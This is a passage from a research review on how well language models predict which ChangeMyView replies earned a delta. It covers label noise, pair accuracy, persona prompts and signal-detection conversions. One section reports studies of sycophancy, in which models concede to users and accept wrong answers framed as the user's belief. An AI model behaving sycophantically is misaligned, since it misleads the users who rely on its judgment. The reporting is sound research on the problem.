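A delta is fairly strong evidence that a reply helped, because the poster has explained their change of view in writing, but a missing delta is only weak evidence that a reply failed. So when a judge fails to predict a delta, it probably missed something, but when it predicts one that the poster didn't give, the reply may still have been persuasive. Matched pairs reduce this problem because the judge only has to prefer the reply with the delta, not decide that the other one failed.

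### How well people predict deltas

Tan and colleagues asked people about posters in their pilot, so it doesn't show whether people can tell a winning reply from a losing one. In *Persuasive Influence Detection*, Hidey and McKeown (2018) tested people on the matched pairs. They showed online workers the original post and both challengers' messages, with the winner and loser in random order. The workers said whether the poster would find each argument convincing and then ranked the two. They had to spend at least five minutes on each discussion and justify each answer in at least 20 words.

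Three workers judged each of 200 discussions, and their majority vote picked the winner in 54.8% of pairs. The margin of error for 200 pairs is about seven points either way, so the workers may have been guessing. A model that Hidey and McKeown trained on earlier ChangeMyView discussions was right in 72.0% of the same pairs.

The workers did badly even though the instructions asked them to think about the poster rather than their own taste. But they had no training in persuasion, and an expert might do better. Hidey and McKeown weren't surprised by the result, because if people could easily tell what would persuade a poster, challengers would probably succeed more often.

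Guo and colleagues asked for ratings instead of a choice. Their 29 annotators, who were US military reservists, read 72 discussions of around 50 comments each and rated each comment's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The annotators' agreement was limited, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.400. This statistic is similar to Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two raters.

The 102 comments with deltas received an average rating of 3.42, and the 2,844 without received 3.18. The correlation between a comment's average rating and whether it had earned a delta was only 0.16. That figure makes the ratings look worse than they were, because correlations with a yes/no label tend to be low when one answer is very rare. The AUC, which doesn't have this problem, was 0.77. (This is surprisingly high for a gap of a quarter of a point, and would make sense only if most comments had very similar average ratings.)

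The annotators' AUC of 0.77 came from an easier task than the pair accuracy of 55% did. The comments without deltas included brief remarks and the poster's own replies, whereas the losing half of a matched pair is always an argument of some length on a similar subject. The annotators also tended to rate long comments highly, and word count alone predicted a high rating with an AUC of about 0.83.

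In a follow-up study, 46 computer science students rated comments and explained why. Of their 486 ratings of comments without deltas, 249 were high, and of their 104 ratings of comments with deltas, 28 were low. These proportions don't describe the forum as a whole, because Guo and colleagues chose comments that their model had gotten wrong. The students' reasons are more useful, because they show that students often approved of comments that attacked the poster's logic, including ones that had not changed the poster's view.

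They also dismissed some comments with deltas as "not an argument". The researchers looked more closely and found that these comments often related to a claim in an earlier comment and formed part of a longer argument. A language-model judge that is given only one comment could make the same mistake.

### What wrong labels do to a judge's score

If some deltas point to the wrong reply, even an excellent judge will have a mediocre score. Suppose a judge picks the reply that was really more persuasive to the poster in a share *a* of pairs. Suppose also that the label is wrong in a share *e* of pairs, for instance because the poster never read the better reply, and that these errors are unrelated to the judge's.

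The judge then matches the label in two situations. Both are right in a share *a*(1 − *e*) of pairs. Both are wrong in a share (1 − *a*)*e*, and they still match, because a pair contains only one wrong choice. Adding these gives:

observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 30% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 80% of the time would score 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62), and a perfect judge would score 70%.

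| Share of labels that are wrong | Score of a judge that is right 60% of the time | Score of a judge that is right 80% of the time | Score of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 58% | 74% | 90% |
| 20% | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| 30% | 54% | 62% | 70% |

Wrong labels also shrink the difference between two judges' scores, multiplying it by 1 − 2*e*. With 30% of labels wrong, a real difference of 20 points becomes 8. Cohen's kappa on balanced pairs shrinks by the same factor, from 0.6 to 0.24 for the judge that is right 80% of the time. The better judge should still score higher, but researchers need more pairs to be confident that it is better.

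The value of *e* for the Winning Arguments corpus is unknown, and measuring it would require an independent record of what changed each poster's mind. A perfect judge scores 1 − *e*. If the errors are random, the 71.9% that Hidey and McKeown's best model reached on the test pairs therefore suggests that no more than about 28% of the labels are wrong. But if posters tend to overlook short replies, for example, a model can learn to choose the longer one and match many of the wrong labels too, so its score could be higher than 1 − *e*.

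Random label errors are not much of an excuse for a judge that scores close to 50%. Solving the formula for *a* gives:

*a* = (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

If a judge agrees with 55% of the labels and 30% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy is (0.55 − 0.30) / (1 − 2 × 0.30), or 62.5%. It would still choose the less persuasive reply more than a third of the time.

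## Choosing which of two replies earned the delta

The matched pairs in the Winning Arguments corpus provide the most direct test of a language-model judge. In the main tests, models picked the reply that earned the delta about 54% to 65% of the time. The input the models received and the way researchers turned their answers into a choice affected the result more than which model was used.

### Scoring the two replies separately

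Labruna and colleagues gave the 807 test pairs to five models released in 2024 and 2025. They first showed both replies together, but the models favoured the second so strongly that the researchers dropped this format and had the models score each reply separately from 1 to 10. The table gives each model's pair accuracy as a percentage.

| What the model did | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenAI o3 |
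|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored the reply alone | 56.7 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Scored the reply alone and explained the score | 56.3 | 60.7 | 56.4 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| Scored the reply after reading the post | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 59.0 |
| Read the post and explained the score | 54.5 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 60.4 |
| Scored six persuasion strategies (average) | 60.7 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
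| Scored six persuasion strategies (trained network) | 61.3 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 64.5 |

Without the original post, the models did only a little better than guessing. Adding it raised every model's accuracy by 3 to 6 points, as one would expect, since the post contains the poster's reasons.

Asking for an explanation raised Gemma's accuracy by 7 points when the model saw only the reply, but lowered Llama's by 5 points when the model also had the post.

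With 807 pairs, each figure in the table has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The paper reports no significance test for the improvement from adding the post, but it is probably real because it appeared in all five models.

### Scoring six persuasion strategies

The last two rows of the table come from a method that Labruna and colleagues designed. It uses a standard list of six strategies from earlier research on propaganda and persuasion:

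- **Attack on reputation** targets a person or group instead of the topic.
- **Justification** supports a statement with an explanation or an appeal.
- **Simplification** makes a problem, its causes or the available choices look simpler than they are.
- **Distraction** draws attention away from the main topic.
- **Call** urges the reader to act or think in a certain way.
- **Manipulative wording** uses loaded, exaggerated or confusing language.

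The method has three steps:

1. The model receives the post, one reply and the description of one strategy. It writes a short analysis of the reply's strengths and weaknesses and of whether the reply uses that strategy. The prompt tells it to assume that the strategy is absent unless it is certain.
2. The model receives its own analysis together with the post and the reply, and gives a persuasiveness score from 1 to 10. It repeats both steps for the other strategies, which produces six scores for each reply.
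3. The researchers combine the scores. The simple version averages each reply's six scores and picks the reply with the higher average. The other version passes the scores to a small neural network, which has learned from earlier pairs which patterns of scores go with a delta.

A judgment on one pair therefore takes 24 requests to the model, compared with two for ordinary independent scoring.

The network also receives three summaries of each reply's scores, namely their average, their variance and a measure called entropy. For scores *s*₁ to *s*₆, the entropy is

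H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + … + *s*₆)

Entropy is highest when all six scores are equal and falls when a few strategies dominate. Suppose the model gives commenter B's reply about e-book licences the scores 7, 7, 6, 8, 6 and 8. The average is 7, the variance is 0.67, and the entropy is close to its maximum because the scores are similar. The six scores and these three statistics give nine numbers for each reply and 18 for each pair. The researchers trained the network on 2,746 pairs and used another 710 to choose its settings.

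The network did better than the plain average for all five models, but the gain was statistically significant only for o3, which went from 60.6% to 64.5% (p = 0.03). That result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because if the network had no real advantage and the five tests were independent, at least one would still give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 14% of the time. The paper reports no significance tests comparing either version to ordinary scoring with the post.

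Longer prompts and extra reasoning don't seem to explain the results. The researchers had four of the models write six general analyses of each reply, using prompts at least as long as the originals but with no mention of strategies. Averaging the scores from these analyses gave 57.5% to 60.6%, which was 0.1 to 5.2 points below the strategy version for every model.

The six scores may not measure six different things. Every model gave winning replies higher average scores on all six strategies, including distraction and manipulative wording. The wording of the second prompt is a more likely explanation than ChangeMyView posters being especially receptive to distraction. The prompt asks how persuasive the reply is, not how much it uses the strategy, so a reply that attacks no one's reputation can still get an 8 for attacking reputations because it is a good reply.

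Labruna and colleagues compared the scores with human labels on 536 news articles and found that their method detected the strategies better than a simple yes/no question. But they had to choose a cut-off score for each strategy, and for manipulative wording the best cut-off for three of the four models was 0, which labels every article as manipulative because the scale starts at 1.

Accuracy also varied by subject. Gemma's averaged scores picked the winner in 69.9% of pairs about food and culture, but in only 59.4% of those about economics and politics. Labruna and colleagues suggest that opinions are more entrenched on political subjects. With the trained network, o3's accuracy was 64–66% on all four groups of topics, so the difference may depend more on the model than on the subject.

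### Asking for a choice directly

Arnaudo and colleagues used 800 of the same test pairs, leaving out those with very short or very long replies. They asked GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, directly which reply had earned the delta. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then compared this method with several simple statistical models that predict the winner from measured features of the replies.

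| Method | Training pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini's direct choice | None | 56.9% | 54.2–59.9% |
| Length of the reply | 400 | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |
| 16 qualities that GPT-5.4 named without seeing any replies | 400 | 61.3% | 58.0–64.6% |
| 29 features found by comparing replies | 400 | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0% |
| Hand-built features from 2016 | 400 | 63.8% | 60.4–67.0% |
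| Embeddings | 3,411 | 64.9% | 61.5–68.0% |

The 29 features came from GPT-5.4 mini itself. It compared 300 exchanges from the training set, two at a time, and described in its own words how they differed. Its 6,000 comparisons produced more than 17,000 different phrases. GPT-5.4 grouped the common ones, and the 29 groups that described the challenger's reply became the features. GPT-5.4 mini then rated every reply from 0 to 10 on each feature, and a simple statistical model learned from 400 pairs how much weight to give each rating.

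The hand-built features come from Tan and colleagues and include word counts, style and overlap with the post. Embeddings are long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. They predict well here but are hard to interpret, whereas the discovered features have names people can understand.

Some of these features predict the winner by themselves. The reply with more concrete illustration won in 60.4% of pairs, so always choosing that reply would have done slightly better than asking the model which reply won. This comparison is a little unfair, because concrete illustration is the best of 29 features and some of its lead may be luck. The reply that qualified its claims more carefully won in 59.6% of pairs. Emotional appeal (51.6%) and a confrontational tone (48.5%) made no clear difference.

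The direct choice was less accurate than choosing by reply length, but the intervals overlap a lot, so the difference could easily be chance. The 5.7-point gap between the direct choice and the discovered features is less likely to be chance, because its margin of error is about 4.4 points if the errors in the two figures are independent.

Some other results are higher, but they are hard to compare with these. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, asked three models to choose directly between the replies in the same 807 test pairs. Llama-3-70B was right 64.9% of the time, Mixtral 61.7% and Gemma-2-9B 56.9%. The paper doesn't mention randomising or swapping the order of the replies, so a preference for one position could have raised or lowered these figures.

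Hoang and colleagues also had the models rate both replies on eight qualities, such as how interesting or shareable they were, and trained a classifier on the ratings. It was 73% to 83% accurate, far above anything in the tables. But it appears to have classified replies one at a time rather than in pairs, so this is not pair accuracy. The models also rated both replies in a single prompt, so if the winning reply usually came in the same position, the classifier could have learned to recognise that position from the ratings.

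### Whether the model remembered the discussions

The discussions in the corpus date from 2013 to 2015 and are publicly available, so a model's training data may include them. A model that had memorized which replies earned deltas would score well without assessing the arguments.

Arnaudo and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 mini had memorized the outcomes of exchanges. They took 1,600 exchanges, half of which had ended in a delta, and removed identifying details from the text. The model answered yes or no to whether the reply had changed the poster's view. One version of the prompt didn't indicate where the exchange came from, while the other named ChangeMyView and explained what a delta is. The researchers reasoned that if the model had memorized outcomes, it would recall them more easily when it was told the source, so its answers would be more accurate with the second prompt.

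Naming the forum didn't improve the model's accuracy, which was 53.6% with or without the name. The estimated effect was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to +2.3. Naming it did change many of the answers. The model corrected 184 or 185 of its earlier errors but made almost exactly as many new ones. Mostly, it answered more often that a view had changed. Without the forum's name, it was right about 69.4% of the replies that had failed but only 37.9% of those that had succeeded, because it tended to answer that no view had changed.

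The test could miss some memorization if the words of a reply trigger recall more strongly than the name of the forum, because the model would then recall outcomes equally well both times. The low accuracy is better evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized many of the outcomes should have been right much more than 53.6% of the time. This evidence covers only GPT-5.4 mini, and other models may have memorized more.

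Labruna and colleagues dealt with the same worry by testing their strategy method on newer data. They used a set of arguments that Anthropic published in September 2024, after the training data of their two models had ended. It includes readers' agreement before and after reading, on a scale from 1 to 7. The trained network predicted readers' final agreement with a typical error of 0.82 points, compared with 0.99 for o3 when they asked it directly. Memory can't explain this gain, but the result doesn't show that the strategies were responsible, because the network had learned from 2,757 examples and o3 had seen none.

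### Forecasts from unfinished discussions

A model can also forecast, partway through a discussion, whether it will end in a delta. *Change My View?* cut discussions off at a random point and asked two Llama 3.1 models to rate from 1 to 10 how likely the poster was to change their mind. It converted each rating *k* into a probability using (*k* − 1)/9, so a rating of 7 became 0.67.

They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if a delta followed and 0 if not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.67 adds 0.11 if the poster gives a delta and 0.44 if not. The Brier skill score then compares the result with a reference forecast:

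skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference Brier score)

The reference forecast gives every discussion the same probability, equal to the overall share of discussions that end in a delta. A negative skill score means the model's forecasts are worse than the reference forecast.

| Model | Brier score | Skill | Brier score after rescaling | Skill after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | −0.222 | 0.236 | −0.022 |
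| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.312 | −0.350 | 0.238 | −0.030 |

The models' raw probabilities were poor, and the larger model's were worse. The researchers used a small amount of data to rescale them, which corrects for overconfidence or general overoptimism. This helped a lot, but both models still did slightly worse than the reference.

The paper also reports a large improvement in F1, a measure that combines two things: the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and the share of actual deltas that it finds. Rescaling raised the larger model's F1 from 0.555 to 0.776, but this probably doesn't mean that its forecasts became informative. The published skill scores imply a reference Brier score of about 0.231, which fits a set in which 64% of discussions ended in a delta. Answering "yes" every time would then be right 64% of the time and find every delta, for an F1 of

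2 × 0.64 × 1 / (0.64 + 1) = 0.78

So the rescaled forecasts were no better on this measure than always answering yes. (A delta rate of 36% would fit the reference score too, but an F1 of 0.776 would then require much better forecasts than the skill scores suggest.)

These results are weaker evidence of how well models judge arguments than the results on pairs, because the model had to guess how a discussion would continue and how open the poster was to changing their mind. Tan and colleagues had found that openness almost impossible to predict from the original post.

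### Do low scores mean that models judge persuasion badly?

These results suggest a simple argument against language-model judges:

1. The delta marks the more convincing reply in each pair.
2. Models rarely pick that reply more than 65% of the time.
3. A good judge of what is convincing would pick it much more often.
4. Therefore, models are bad judges of what is convincing.

The delta often goes to the more convincing reply, but not always, since the poster may have overlooked the better reply or read it too late. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, about as many as Hidey and McKeown's results allow if the errors are random. By the formula for wrong labels in the previous section, the 64.5% from o3's scores and the trained network would then correspond to a true accuracy of 86%, and GPT-5.4 mini's 56.9% to only 67%. Wrong labels could therefore explain why the best result isn't higher,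 but the direct choice would still be weak after correcting for them.

**The models tested rarely pick the reply that earned the delta more than 65% of the time.** They don't include the strongest models available in late 2026. A more capable model might do better, though the existing results give little reason to expect it. When Labruna and colleagues had five models read the post and then score the replies, o3 was the least accurate, behind the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

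The weakest premise is that a good judge would much more often pick the reply that earned the delta. Nobody knows how well an excellent judge could do with only the text. Hidey and McKeown's online workers did no better than most of the models, which suggests that the task is hard but doesn't make the models good judges.

The choice might be hard partly because the judge knows almost nothing about the poster. The poster in the library example might be a councillor who has to cut a budget, or a student who dislikes carrying heavy books. B's point about the cost of licences would matter much more to the councillor.

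*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such facts help. The researchers collected each poster's earlier Reddit posts and comments, 784 on average. One trained model searched this history for material relevant to the new post, and a second summarised what the first had found in a short profile. A third model then read the profile, the post and one reply, and predicted whether the reply would earn a delta. The researchers trained the second model to produce profiles like those that had led to correct predictions.

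| Model making the prediction | F1 without profile | F1 with profile | AUC without profile | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.616 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.328 | 0.466 | 0.654 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.642 | 0.630 |

By AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks the replies, the profile helped Llama-3.3-70B put about three more pairs in a hundred in the right order and made GPT-4o mini's ranking slightly worse. The paper emphasises the rise in Llama-3.3-70B's F1, from 33% to 47%, but F1, unlike AUC, can rise just because a model answers yes more or less often.

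Knowing more about the poster therefore seems to help a little, but not enough to make a mediocre judge good. The profiles may have left out what mattered, since someone's old comments about games or football may not reveal why they care about library budgets. Another approach is to change the model's role without changing the facts it is given. Chen and colleagues compared a model answering as the poster with one answering as an outside observer.

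### Simple models do better with the same text

Wrong labels and missing facts make the argument against model judges much weaker, but they don't fully answer it. The statistical models that Arnaudo and colleagues tested had the same wrong labels and no more information about the poster than GPT-5.4 mini had, yet they predicted the delta more accurately than its direct choice did. Even a model that received only the grammatical category of each word was right 60.5% of the time. The text must therefore contain useful information that the direct choice didn't use.

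This comparison is arguably unfair to GPT-5.4 mini, because the statistical models learned from hundreds or thousands of pairs what tends to earn a delta, while GPT-5.4 mini received no examples. A person new to ChangeMyView might also do worse than someone who had studied 400 past results.

GPT-5.4 mini had rated every reply on all 29 features, so the features contained no information from outside its own reading. Accuracy was 62.6% when a simple statistical model learned how to weigh these ratings, compared with 56.9% when GPT-5.4 mini weighed everything itself. The 16 qualities that GPT-5.4 had named without seeing any replies worked almost as well. o3's strategy scores also predicted the delta better after a network had learned to combine them.

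GPT-5.4 mini seems to be fairly good at recognising qualities that matter, such as concrete examples and careful claims, but less good at deciding how much each one matters to ChangeMyView posters. The evidence supports the claim that a model's overall verdict makes poor use of what the model can detect in the text, but not the broader claim that models judge persuasion badly. A few hundred labelled pairs are enough to correct part of this problem.

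A trained model can predict more deltas without judging persuasion any better, because it can learn from anything that goes along with a delta, including things that don't make an argument more convincing, such as its length. Some of the 29 features may partly stand in for length, since a longer reply has more room for examples and qualifications. A judge that ignored length could therefore score a few points lower on this test and still recognise convincing arguments just as well.

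## Asking the model to answer as the original poster

A model can play the original poster and answer whether a reply has changed its view, instead of judging the reply from outside the discussion. Chen and colleagues tried both roles on the same replies. Models accepted more arguments when they played the poster, but in that role none of them came close to matching the deltas the real posters awarded.

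### Three different questions

A prompt can ask about the library post in three ways:

- **"Which reply is better?"** asks about the quality of the arguments.
- **"Would this reply change the poster's mind?"** asks for a prediction about someone else. The model can take into account that the poster cared about money, and that most replies on the forum fail.
- **"Would this reply change your mind, if you held this view?"** asks the model to adopt the view and react to the reply.

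A delta directly tests only whether the model predicted the poster's reaction. The role-play question helps predict deltas only if the model, in its role, reacts much as the poster did. Suppose the model plays a reasonable person who thinks e-books save money, and this person changes their mind when a commenter explains how e-book licences work. If the real poster was too stubborn to change their mind, the researcher counts an error, even though the model played a believable person.

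Researchers still have a reason to ask a model to answer as the original poster, because many of them use language models as stand-ins for people in simulated elections and online discussions. These simulations are inaccurate if the models' stated opinions shift more or less easily than people's do.

### How the experiment worked

Chen and colleagues took direct replies that had earned a delta without any further exchange. They paired each one with a randomly chosen unsuccessful direct reply to the same post, which produced the 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. Unlike the pairs in the Winning Arguments corpus, these are not matched by vocabulary.

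Eight models read the replies one at a time. In the poster's role, the prompt told the model it had written the post and asked whether the reply had changed its view. In the observer's role, the prompt called the model an impartial external observer and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The two prompts were otherwise very similar and used the same definition of a changed view. Neither told the model that half the replies had earned deltas.

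When the models answered as the original poster, their agreement with the real posters (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had earned deltas, so these values correspond to accuracies of 54.0% and 58.9%.

Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this. Seven of the eight models mostly repeated their answers across three runs of the experiment, but MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same answer all three times for only 58.5% of replies.

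### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

The models' total error rates were between 41.1% and 46.1%, but the models differed in the kinds of errors they made. A false positive is a "yes" to a reply that earned no delta, and a false negative is a "no" to a reply that earned one. Chen and colleagues report both as shares of all judgments. Half the replies earned a delta and half did not, so doubling each figure gives the error rate for that group of replies. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's false positives were 37.6% of all its judgments, so it said yes to 75.2% of the replies that earned no delta.

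| Model and role | "Yes" to winning replies | "Yes" to losing replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as poster | 38% | 27% | 55.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as poster | 57% | 44% | 56.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as poster | 84% | 75% | 54.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as observer | 24% | 17% | 53.2% |

GLM-4.7 rejected most arguments, including most of those that had persuaded the real poster. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B also made more false negatives than false positives. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite conceded to nearly every argument, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5.5 also made more false positives than false negatives. MiniMax-M2.5 made both kinds of error about equally often.

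These differences matter if someone uses the answers to simulate people. Although the two models are about equally accurate, posters simulated with Gemini would change their minds about most things, while posters simulated with GLM would do so much less often.

### From poster to observer

All eight models answered yes less often as observers, and in that role they made far more false negatives than false positives. The change was largest for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, whose false positives fell from 37.6% to 8.6% of all judgments while its false negatives rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. GLM-4.7, which had already answered no to most arguments as the original poster, gave the same answer in both roles 90% of the time.

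Gemini gave the same answer in both roles for only 41% of replies and changed its answer for the other 59%. Its share of "yes" answers also fell by 59 percentage points, from about 80% as the poster to 20% as an observer, so nearly all the changes must have been from yes to no. It seems to have applied a much stricter standard as an observer, and it had also accepted almost all the replies it accepted in that role when answering as the poster.

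The stricter standard didn't make Gemini more accurate overall. Its "yes" answers were right 58% of the time, up from 53%, but it missed about three-quarters of the winning replies. The effect also varied by model and argument. On average, replies that used logical argument lost more "yes" answers than replies that relied only on emotion or credibility.

### Is it sycophancy?

Chen and colleagues suggest that models playing the poster concede because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A challenger's reply to "your" post resembles a user's disagreement with the model. A model acting as an observer is less prone to agree because the reply is addressed to someone else.

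Other experiments make this plausible. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then showed them a conflicting answer from another model. The models were more likely to accept the conflicting answer when it came as a user's follow-up than when they judged both answers side by side. They also accepted it more often when the follow-up included detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

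Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a wrong answer to exam questions, either as the user's own belief ("I believe") or as someone else's ("they believe"). Across seven small models, agreement with the wrong answer was 13.6% higher on average when the belief was the user's own. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model's agreement on one set of topics was 93% when the prompt was written as a chat with a casual friend and 5% when the prompt was neutral.

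*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that language models playing the target of persuasion shifted their views even in response to trivial arguments, while a simulated target with a more explicit model of its beliefs did not.

None of these experiments tested quite the same thing. The exam questions had correct answers, so agreeing with a wrong one was clearly a mistake, but it may be reasonable for a poster to change their mind in response to a good argument. Sycophancy also doesn't explain why three of the eight models rejected too many arguments while playing the poster, unless something else had already made those models resistant.

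Another possible explanation is that the observers were using what they knew about the forum. Most replies on ChangeMyView earn no delta, so "no" is a sensible default prediction. A person playing the poster has less reason to think about how often other people's replies succeed. If so, the observers were right about the forum in general and did badly only because the researchers had chosen a sample in which half the replies had earned deltas.

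One result counts against this explanation. When Arnaudo and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini that an exchange came from ChangeMyView, it answered yes more often. But that was a different model, and it may have lacked information about how rare deltas are. Telling the observers that half the replies had earned deltas would be a better test. If they still answered no much more often than the models playing the poster, knowledge of the forum would be a poor explanation.

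The models accepted more arguments when answering for themselves than when answering as the original poster. By contrast, people tend to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

### Models agree with one another more than with posters

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' answers with one another. Kappa between pairs of models playing the poster ranged from 0.190 to 0.548. Even the lowest value was higher than any model's kappa with the real posters.

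The lowest kappa, for GLM-4.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, understates how similar the two models are. Gemini answered yes more than twice as often as GLM, so they had to disagree often, and their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.22. The published figures imply that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM accepted. The two models seem to have classified many of the same replies as convincing but used very different thresholds.

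One possible reason models agree with posters less is that models share tendencies that posters don't. Chen and colleagues found some of these, such as favoring replies that use vocabulary close to the post's, while posters tended to reward new content. If this is the reason, combining several models would help little.

The other reason is that some of the delta labels are misleading. In these data, a reply counts as unsuccessful even if it started an exchange that later earned a delta. Errors in the labels lower a model's agreement with posters but not its agreement with other models. If 30% of the labels were wrong at random, GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 would correspond to a true kappa of about 0.45, well within the range of agreement between models, while GPT-4o-mini's would rise only to about 0.20. Wrong labels could explain much of the gap for the best model.

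### What these results would mean for pairs

Choosing between two replies is easier than judging one, so the 58.9% accuracy on single replies can't be compared directly with the 60–65% that some models reached on pairs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study yes/no decisions, offers a way to convert the two figures to the same scale.

As *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains, the theory assumes that all the evidence in a case adds up to one number, and that the answer is "yes" if this number is above a threshold. Here the number is how strongly the model's reading of a reply suggests that it changed the poster's view. The conversion takes four steps:

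1. Assume that this number follows a bell curve for winning replies and another for losing replies, that both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and that their averages are *d*′ apart.
2. Assume that the threshold is halfway between the averages, so the model makes both kinds of error equally often. Its accuracy on single replies is then Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.
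3. Find *d*′ from the accuracy. For GPT-5.5, Φ(*d*′/2) = 0.589, so *d*′/2 = 0.225 and *d*′ = 0.45.
4. In a pair, the model is right if the winner's number is higher than the loser's. If the two numbers vary independently, their difference has an average of *d*′ and a standard deviation of √2. Therefore:

pair accuracy = Φ(*d*′/√2) = Φ(0.45/1.414) = Φ(0.318) ≈ 0.625

GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 corresponds to about 62–63% accuracy on pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's 54.0% converts to about 56% by the same steps. Both figures are within the range of results on the Winning Arguments pairs, so answering as the original poster doesn't seem to have made the models much better or worse at finding the successful reply. The comparison is rough because the two sets of pairs were built differently.

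The halfway threshold is a doubtful assumption, since most of the models leaned one way. A model with a badly placed threshold makes extra errors on single replies that it wouldn't make on pairs, so its pair accuracy would be higher than this calculation suggests. If the two "yes" rates are known, a different formula avoids the problem. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* gives it as

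*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z is the inverse of Φ, the hit rate is the share of winning replies that received a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of losing replies that did. For GLM-4.7 this is z(0.382) − z(0.268) = −0.30 + 0.62 = 0.32, which corresponds to 59% on pairs. MiniMax-M2.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also come out at 59% as posters, so three models with very different habits were about equally good at telling winning replies from losing ones. As an observer, Gemini comes out at 56%, a difference small enough to be chance.

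Both formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, but according to the same paper, this is often false in yes/no tasks. *Forgetting in visual working memory* uses a more general formula that allows for different widths but requires "yes" rates at more than one threshold. If changing Gemini's role only moved its threshold, its two roles provide these rates, and its curves differ in width by only about 5%, so the assumption looks reasonable for this model.

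The assumption that the two numbers in a pair vary independently is probably wrong. Both replies answer the same post, and some posts make a model more likely to answer yes to any reply. This shared variation cancels out within a pair, which makes the choice easier. If the two numbers had a correlation of 0.3, GPT-5.5's estimated pair accuracy would rise from 62.5% to about 65%.

GPT-5.4 mini allows a rough test of the conversion from yes rates to pair accuracy, because Arnaudo and colleagues tested it on both single replies and pairs. On single replies, it answered yes for 37.9% of the winners and 30.6% of the losers, which gives a *d*′ of 0.20 and a predicted pair accuracy of 55.6%. Its actual pair accuracy was 56.9%.

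### Would facts about the poster help?

Chen and colleagues gave the models only the post, so a model playing the library poster had to make up everything else about that person. The obvious remedy is to give the model more information about the poster.

Park and colleagues ran the best available test. Their prompts put the model in the poster's role. When they included a profile of the poster, they told the model to adopt it as its identity and answer in one word whether the comment would change its mind. The profiles improved predictions slightly for two models and not for a third.

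The results depended on the kind of information. The table shows them for Llama-3.3-70B, the model that ranked replies best. AUC is a similar measure to pair accuracy here, except that the two replies can come from different discussions.

| Information about the poster | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.654 |
| Demographic details taken from old posts | 0.657 |
| Selected old posts, without a summary | 0.664 |
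| Profile of recent posts by an untrained model | 0.674 |
| Profile by the trained system | 0.683 |

Demographic details barely helped. An ordinary summary of the poster's recent writing provided about two-thirds of the total gain, and the training that Park and colleagues designed added about one more point. The test covered 168 posts by only 69 people, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

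Giving a model more of the poster's history sometimes lowered its F1. With the poster's ten latest posts and comments, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 rose from 0.328 to 0.370, but with the latest 500 it fell to 0.261. For Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini, every amount of unsummarised history the researchers tried gave a lower F1 than no history. Much of a long comment history has nothing to do with the view under discussion.

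Adding a profile barely helped GPT-5, a stronger model, whose F1 rose from 0.372 to 0.379. This comparison may understate the method's benefit, because the researchers trained the profile system for GPT-4o mini and didn't retrain it for GPT-5.

The profiles may also work partly by making the model answer yes more often, since several of the published examples describe the author as open to other perspectives or willing to reconsider. That could raise F1 without improving the ranking, as happened with GPT-4o mini.

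It is also unclear whether the system found facts that mattered to the posters. Park and colleagues scored each old post or comment by how well a model predicted deltas when its profile of the poster drew on that item. If an old comment revealed something important about a poster, it should tend to help different models. But any two models shared only about a quarter of their five most useful items, and their rankings of all the items were almost unrelated. The scores may be noisy because each poster awarded only a few deltas, or the useful items may be those whose wording happened to push a particular model towards the right answer.

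## Preference for a position in the prompt

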